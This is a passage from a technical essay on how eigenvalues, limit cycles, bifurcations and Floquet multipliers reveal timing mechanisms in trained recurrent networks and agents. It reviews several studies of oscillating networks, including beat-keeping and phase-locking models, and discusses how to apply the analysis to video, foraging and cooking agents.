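For example, an eigenvalue with a modulus of 0.98 and an angle of 2π/7 produces an oscillation with a period of seven steps. Its amplitude falls to 87% of its previous value with each cycle and halves in about 34 steps. A positive real eigenvalue has an angle of zero, so the displacement grows or decays without oscillating. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, the displacement stays constant, which allows a counter to hold its count. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes fixed points with eigenvalues close to 1 in networks that accumulate evidence as they process a text.

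The method is supported by the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which shows that the full network behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a modulus of exactly 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a perfect counter or an oscillation that neither grows nor fades, which are two of the most interesting cases for timing. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), this limitation hasn't caused major problems in practice.

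### Ringing and limit cycles

The seven-step oscillation in the example is ringing, so it eventually fades, and doubling the initial push doubles its height. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states to which the network returns after a small disturbance, so its oscillation continues indefinitely and soon regains its earlier height even if the push is doubled.

The two are easy to confuse in a spectrum. Over the video agent's 20 steps, the ringing would lose only a third of its height. Even over 100 steps, its decay would widen the spectral peak by less than one frequency bin. A longer recording helps only if the input is constant, because changing observations keep driving the oscillation and the peak at 1/7 never disappears. Because the eigenvalue's modulus is so close to 1, an input with a period of seven steps drives the oscillation about 43 times as strongly as a constant input of the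 same size.

If r is above 1, the oscillation grows until the network's nonlinear functions limit it, and it often settles into a limit cycle. Linearisation gives the initial frequency and growth rate but not the final amplitude, and the frequency may shift as the oscillation grows.

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four frequency bands. A short pulse selected the band, and the input then stayed at zero for more than four seconds. In one network, they found two fixed points, each with a single pair of complex eigenvalues with modulus above 1. These eigenvalues predicted rhythms of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When the network ran without input or noise, its spectrum peaked at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz, about 4% and 7% lower than predicted.

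Both fixed points belong to the same network with the same input, so the frequency depends on where the hidden state starts. An analyst who searches near the wrong state will calculate a frequency that the network doesn't use in the task.

### Why an LSTM needs both of its vectors

An LSTM passes on two vectors, and each affects the next step. Its Jacobian therefore has four blocks, as *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) sets out:

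$$
J=\begin{bmatrix}
\dfrac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} & \dfrac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\\[2ex]
\dfrac{\partial h_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} & \dfrac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}
\end{bmatrix}.
$$

With 256 hidden units, the full matrix is 512 × 512. Using only the hidden-state block can give a wrong answer. For example, a single unit with a forget gate of 0.98 and no recurrent weights has a hidden-state block of zero, because its next hidden value doesn't depend directly on the last one. Judged by that block alone, any disturbance would disappear after one step, but the cell state keeps 98% of it at each step. The full matrix has eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0, which give the correct result that the disturbance takes about 34 steps to halve.

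Slow decay is also common in untrained LSTMs. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, analysed networks with random weights and found that the forget gate can make many eigenvalues cluster near 1. Long memory in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that it learned to keep time.

### One delay, two kinds of solution

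Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained networks of 100 units on a series of delayed decisions. In the simplest task, the network received a positive or negative pulse, waited for a fixed delay with no cue for when to respond, and then produced an output with the same sign. Training penalized any output before the response. The network therefore had to keep track of time through activity that cancelled out in its output. Jarne and colleagues trained ten networks from each of two kinds of random initial weights.

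Some networks oscillated during the delay, while others ramped up or slowly decayed. Oscillation was slightly more common, but both kinds performed about equally well. In tasks that also required the network to add up a noisy signal, all the networks oscillated. Because the task alone doesn't determine the mechanism, an oscillator in one trained agent doesn't mean that the next one will have it.

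The frequency also differed between networks trained on the same task but was stable across trials within each network. In tasks with several possible delays, the oscillating networks represented elapsed time by the number of cycles. If a network timed delays of 50 and 100 steps with two and four cycles of a 25-step rhythm, its peak would be at 0.04 cycles per step in both cases, whereas the target frequencies are 0.02 and 0.01.

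On a limit cycle, a network's state gives only the phase, or position within the current cycle, because every cycle passes through the same states. If the oscillation fades, its amplitude also shows which cycle it is, because each cycle is smaller than the last. This would fit the oscillations in these networks, which were transient and ended at a fixed point after the response.

Networks whose initial weights were a random orthogonal matrix were more likely to learn oscillating solutions. The eigenvalues of such a matrix all have a modulus of 1 and are spread around the unit circle. When its activity is near zero, the untrained network therefore oscillates at many frequencies with almost no decay, and training may keep the useful ones. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that training hardly changed the initial rotation speeds in their state-space agents.

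Jarne and colleagues calculated eigenvalues from the recurrent weight matrix W rather than from the Jacobian at a fixed point. For their networks, the two are related by

$$
J=\operatorname{diag}\!\left(1-h^{*2}\right)W,
$$

so they are the same only when all units are at zero. If every unit were at 0.8 or −0.8, each row of W would shrink to 36% of its size, and an eigenvalue of modulus 1.5 would fall to 0.54. A rhythm that seemed to grow would in fact die out within a few steps. The eigenvalues of W are a reasonable guide to how activity starts after a weak pulse, but a poor one to what happens once the units are strongly active.

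The researchers also removed units one at a time. More than 90% of these removals made the output deviate substantially from its target. But removing a unit also moved the eigenvalues, so a deviation doesn't show that the missing unit was keeping time.

### Keeping a beat after the sound stops

A continuing rhythm is easier to study when the task requires one. Zemlianova, Bose and Rinzel (2024), in *Dynamical mechanisms of how an RNN keeps a beat*, trained a network of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory units to follow regular pulses for one second, then continue at the same tempo for another second without them. They used seven tempos from 2 to 8 Hz. A second input, the context cue, encoded the tempo as a constant value throughout each trial, from 0.2 for 2 Hz to 0.8 for 8 Hz.

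Once the pulses stop, no input has a rhythm, so the network must generate the beat itself. The researchers measured the beat over 50 seconds without pulses, which is 25 times the length of a training trial and a much longer test than the four cycles of constant light in the foraging study. However, the network did not have to store the tempo, because the cue still supplied it.

To explain the beat, the researchers grouped the units by when they were most active. Most excitatory units and 72 of the inhibitory ones peaked near the beat, while the other 28 inhibitory units peaked between beats. Silencing the few excitatory units that peaked between beats changed the range of tempos but didn't stop the oscillation. The remaining three groups were all necessary for the network to oscillate over its full range. Zemlianova and colleagues therefore built a reduced model with one variable for the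 average activity of each group:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau_x x' &= -x+W_{xx}F_x(x)+W_{xy}F_y(y)+W_{xz}F_z(z)+W^{in}_xI+b_x\\
\tau_y y' &= -y+W_{yx}F_x(x)+W_{yy}F_y(y)+W_{yz}F_z(z)+W^{in}_yI+b_y\\
\tau_z z' &= -z+W_{zx}F_x(x)+W_{zy}F_y(y)+W_{zz}F_z(z)+W^{in}_zI+b_z
\end{aligned}
$$

Here x is the excitatory group, y the inhibitory group that peaks with it, z the inhibitory group that peaks between beats, and I the context cue. The F functions turn activity into firing rates. When x rises, it drives both inhibitory groups. Group z responds more slowly and suppresses the other two, which removes most of its own drive. As the inhibition fades, x can rise again.

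The model has only three variables, so it is possible to find out how its behaviour depends on the cue. It has a stable fixed point when the cue is below 0.19, a limit cycle between 0.19 and 1.57, and a stable fixed point again above 1.57. The way the limit cycle appears at 0.19 differs from the way it disappears at 1.57.

At the upper end, the cycle shrinks to nothing around a fixed point, which is called a Hopf bifurcation. The rule that frequency equals θ/2π works well there, after converting from steps to seconds. At the lower end, in a homoclinic bifurcation, the cycle is large and its period grows without limit because the state moves very slowly past the place where two fixed points have just disappeared. The eigenvalue that controls this slow passage is real, so its angle is zero and it doesn't give the period. The waveform changes from nearly a sine wave at the upper end to long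 pauses and short bursts at the lower end, which would add strong harmonics to the spectrum.

Zemlianova and colleagues looked for the same changes in the full network. Its oscillation began at a cue of about 0.18, very close to the model's prediction, but ended at about 0.95 rather than the predicted 1.57. The model therefore predicts the type of mechanism well, but not its exact range. The researchers also had to adjust the model by hand, changing two weights (from −7.8 to −4 and from −2.6 to −1) and making group z five times slower than the network's units.

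Their check on the full network has another weakness. They examined only a two-dimensional plane, chosen from runs that began where the reduced model predicted the fixed points would be. Runs from random starting points revealed only the stable fixed point. Searching all 500 dimensions would better test whether the network has the same fixed points as the reduced model.

The study also shows how noise can make ringing look like a self-sustaining rhythm. The researchers plotted the time between beats for cues from 0.1 to 1.1 using a network with noise, but without noise, the network spiralled into a fixed point at a cue of 1.0. The beats at that cue were probably ringing sustained by the noise. A spectrum of the noisy network could therefore show a peak even though the network has no limit cycle at that cue.

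### Locking to an outside rhythm

In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) gave networks of 512 units a reference oscillation of roughly 8 Hz, taken from recordings of rat brains. During each trial, one of two stimuli appeared briefly, and the network then had to produce an oscillation at the reference frequency. After one stimulus, the output had to be nearly in phase with the reference, and after the other it had to come half a cycle later. A spectral peak at the reference frequency is certain in this task because both the input and the correct output have one, so the important question is whether the network adds an oscillator of its own.

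The researchers restricted the recurrent weight matrix to the form

$$
W=\frac{1}{N}\left(m_1n_1^{\top}+m_2n_2^{\top}\right),
$$

where each m and n is a list of N numbers. The recurrent connections can then move the state only within the plane that $m_1$ and $m_2$ span. Two coordinates in this plane and the phase of the reference are enough to describe the dynamics.

The input never stops changing, so there is no fixed point to find. Pals and colleagues instead looked at the network once per cycle of the reference, always at the same phase, like a dancer under a strobe light. If $\kappa_n$ is the position in the plane at flash n, then

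$$
\kappa_{n+1}=P(\kappa_n).
$$

A rhythm locked to the reference is in the same state at each strobe, so it is a fixed point of P. The eigenvalues of the linearised P, called Floquet multipliers, give the factor by which a disturbance changes from one cycle to the next. If all have modulus below 1, the rhythm is a stable limit cycle.

The network had two such cycles, one for each stimulus. While a stimulus was on, only the matching cycle was stable, and the network moved onto it. When the stimulus ended, both cycles were stable again, so the network stayed on that cycle, preserving a memory of the stimulus.

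Pals and colleagues could describe the network as two coupled oscillators, the outside reference and one inside the network. They then designed a simpler network that behaved similarly. One group of its units had no connection to the reference and generated its own rhythm, and two other groups aligned this rhythm with the reference.

Some networks solved the task without an internal oscillator. Their average unit activity stored the stimulus, and they passed the reference through to the output, either directly or inverted. A network with only one pair of vectors m and n can't oscillate without input, and all such networks that learned the task used this pass-through solution. The correct output has a peak at the reference frequency with either solution, but switching the reference off would distinguish them, because a network without an oscillator would settle at a fixed point.

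Training details affected which solution the networks learned. Networks whose initial weights produced oscillations were more likely to develop an internal oscillator, much like Jarne and colleagues' networks with orthogonal weights. Penalizing average activity also tended to produce an oscillator when training used a linear output.

The calculations also showed that, at some reference frequencies and strengths, the internal oscillator locked at two or four times the reference frequency. A distorted copy of the reference has harmonics at those same frequencies, so the location of a spectral peak would not distinguish the two.

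### Applying the calculation to agents

The video agent is the best candidate among the agents discussed so far, because its test on constant frames already holds the input still. A four-step rhythm would be a state s, made up of the cell and hidden states, that returns to itself after four steps:

$$
s=F(F(F(F(s)))).
$$

Multiplying the Jacobians at the four points gives a matrix whose eigenvalues work like the Floquet multipliers. If the largest modulus were 0.5, a small disturbance would eventually halve with every cycle, and the rhythm would continue long after the 20 steps that Pednekar and colleagues tested. Like the original test, this calculation wouldn't distinguish an oscillator from a counter that resets. If the search found no such cycle, the agent might have a slightly different period.

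For the foraging agent, the analyst could hold all inputs constant and repeat the calculation at successive stages of training. If the bifurcation Labash and colleagues proposed did occur, a pair of eigenvalues would cross a modulus of 1 at an angle of 2π/40, or 9 degrees.

Fixed points are harder to find in large networks, where a search can miss some or return far too many. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) describes a search that returned about 1,000 points for each phase of a memory task, including some where the network was still moving slowly. The researchers kept the 100 slowest points and averaged their largest eigenvalues. This kind of average is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't identify the rhythm an agent uses.

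Changing observations are a more basic problem, because each frame of an ordinary video gives the network different equations, so its fixed points move before it can settle. The analyst can still multiply the Jacobians along the path the network takes. The product shows whether disturbances grow or fade on average, but it gives a single frequency only when the input repeats, as in the study by Pals and colleagues.

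Agents that move are harder still, because their surroundings become part of the system. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) deals with a simple loop of this kind, in which an LSTM predicts a chaotic system and receives its own prediction as the next input. The LSTM's predictions vary smoothly, so their effect on the next step has a derivative. A cooking agent chooses between separate actions, so a tiny change in its hidden state usually has no effect on the action, but near a decision boundary it can send the agent to a different square.

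The analyst could freeze the agent's position, but the eigenvalues would then describe an agent that stands still. Freezing it would also remove the clock from the agent that timed intervals by moving its gaze.
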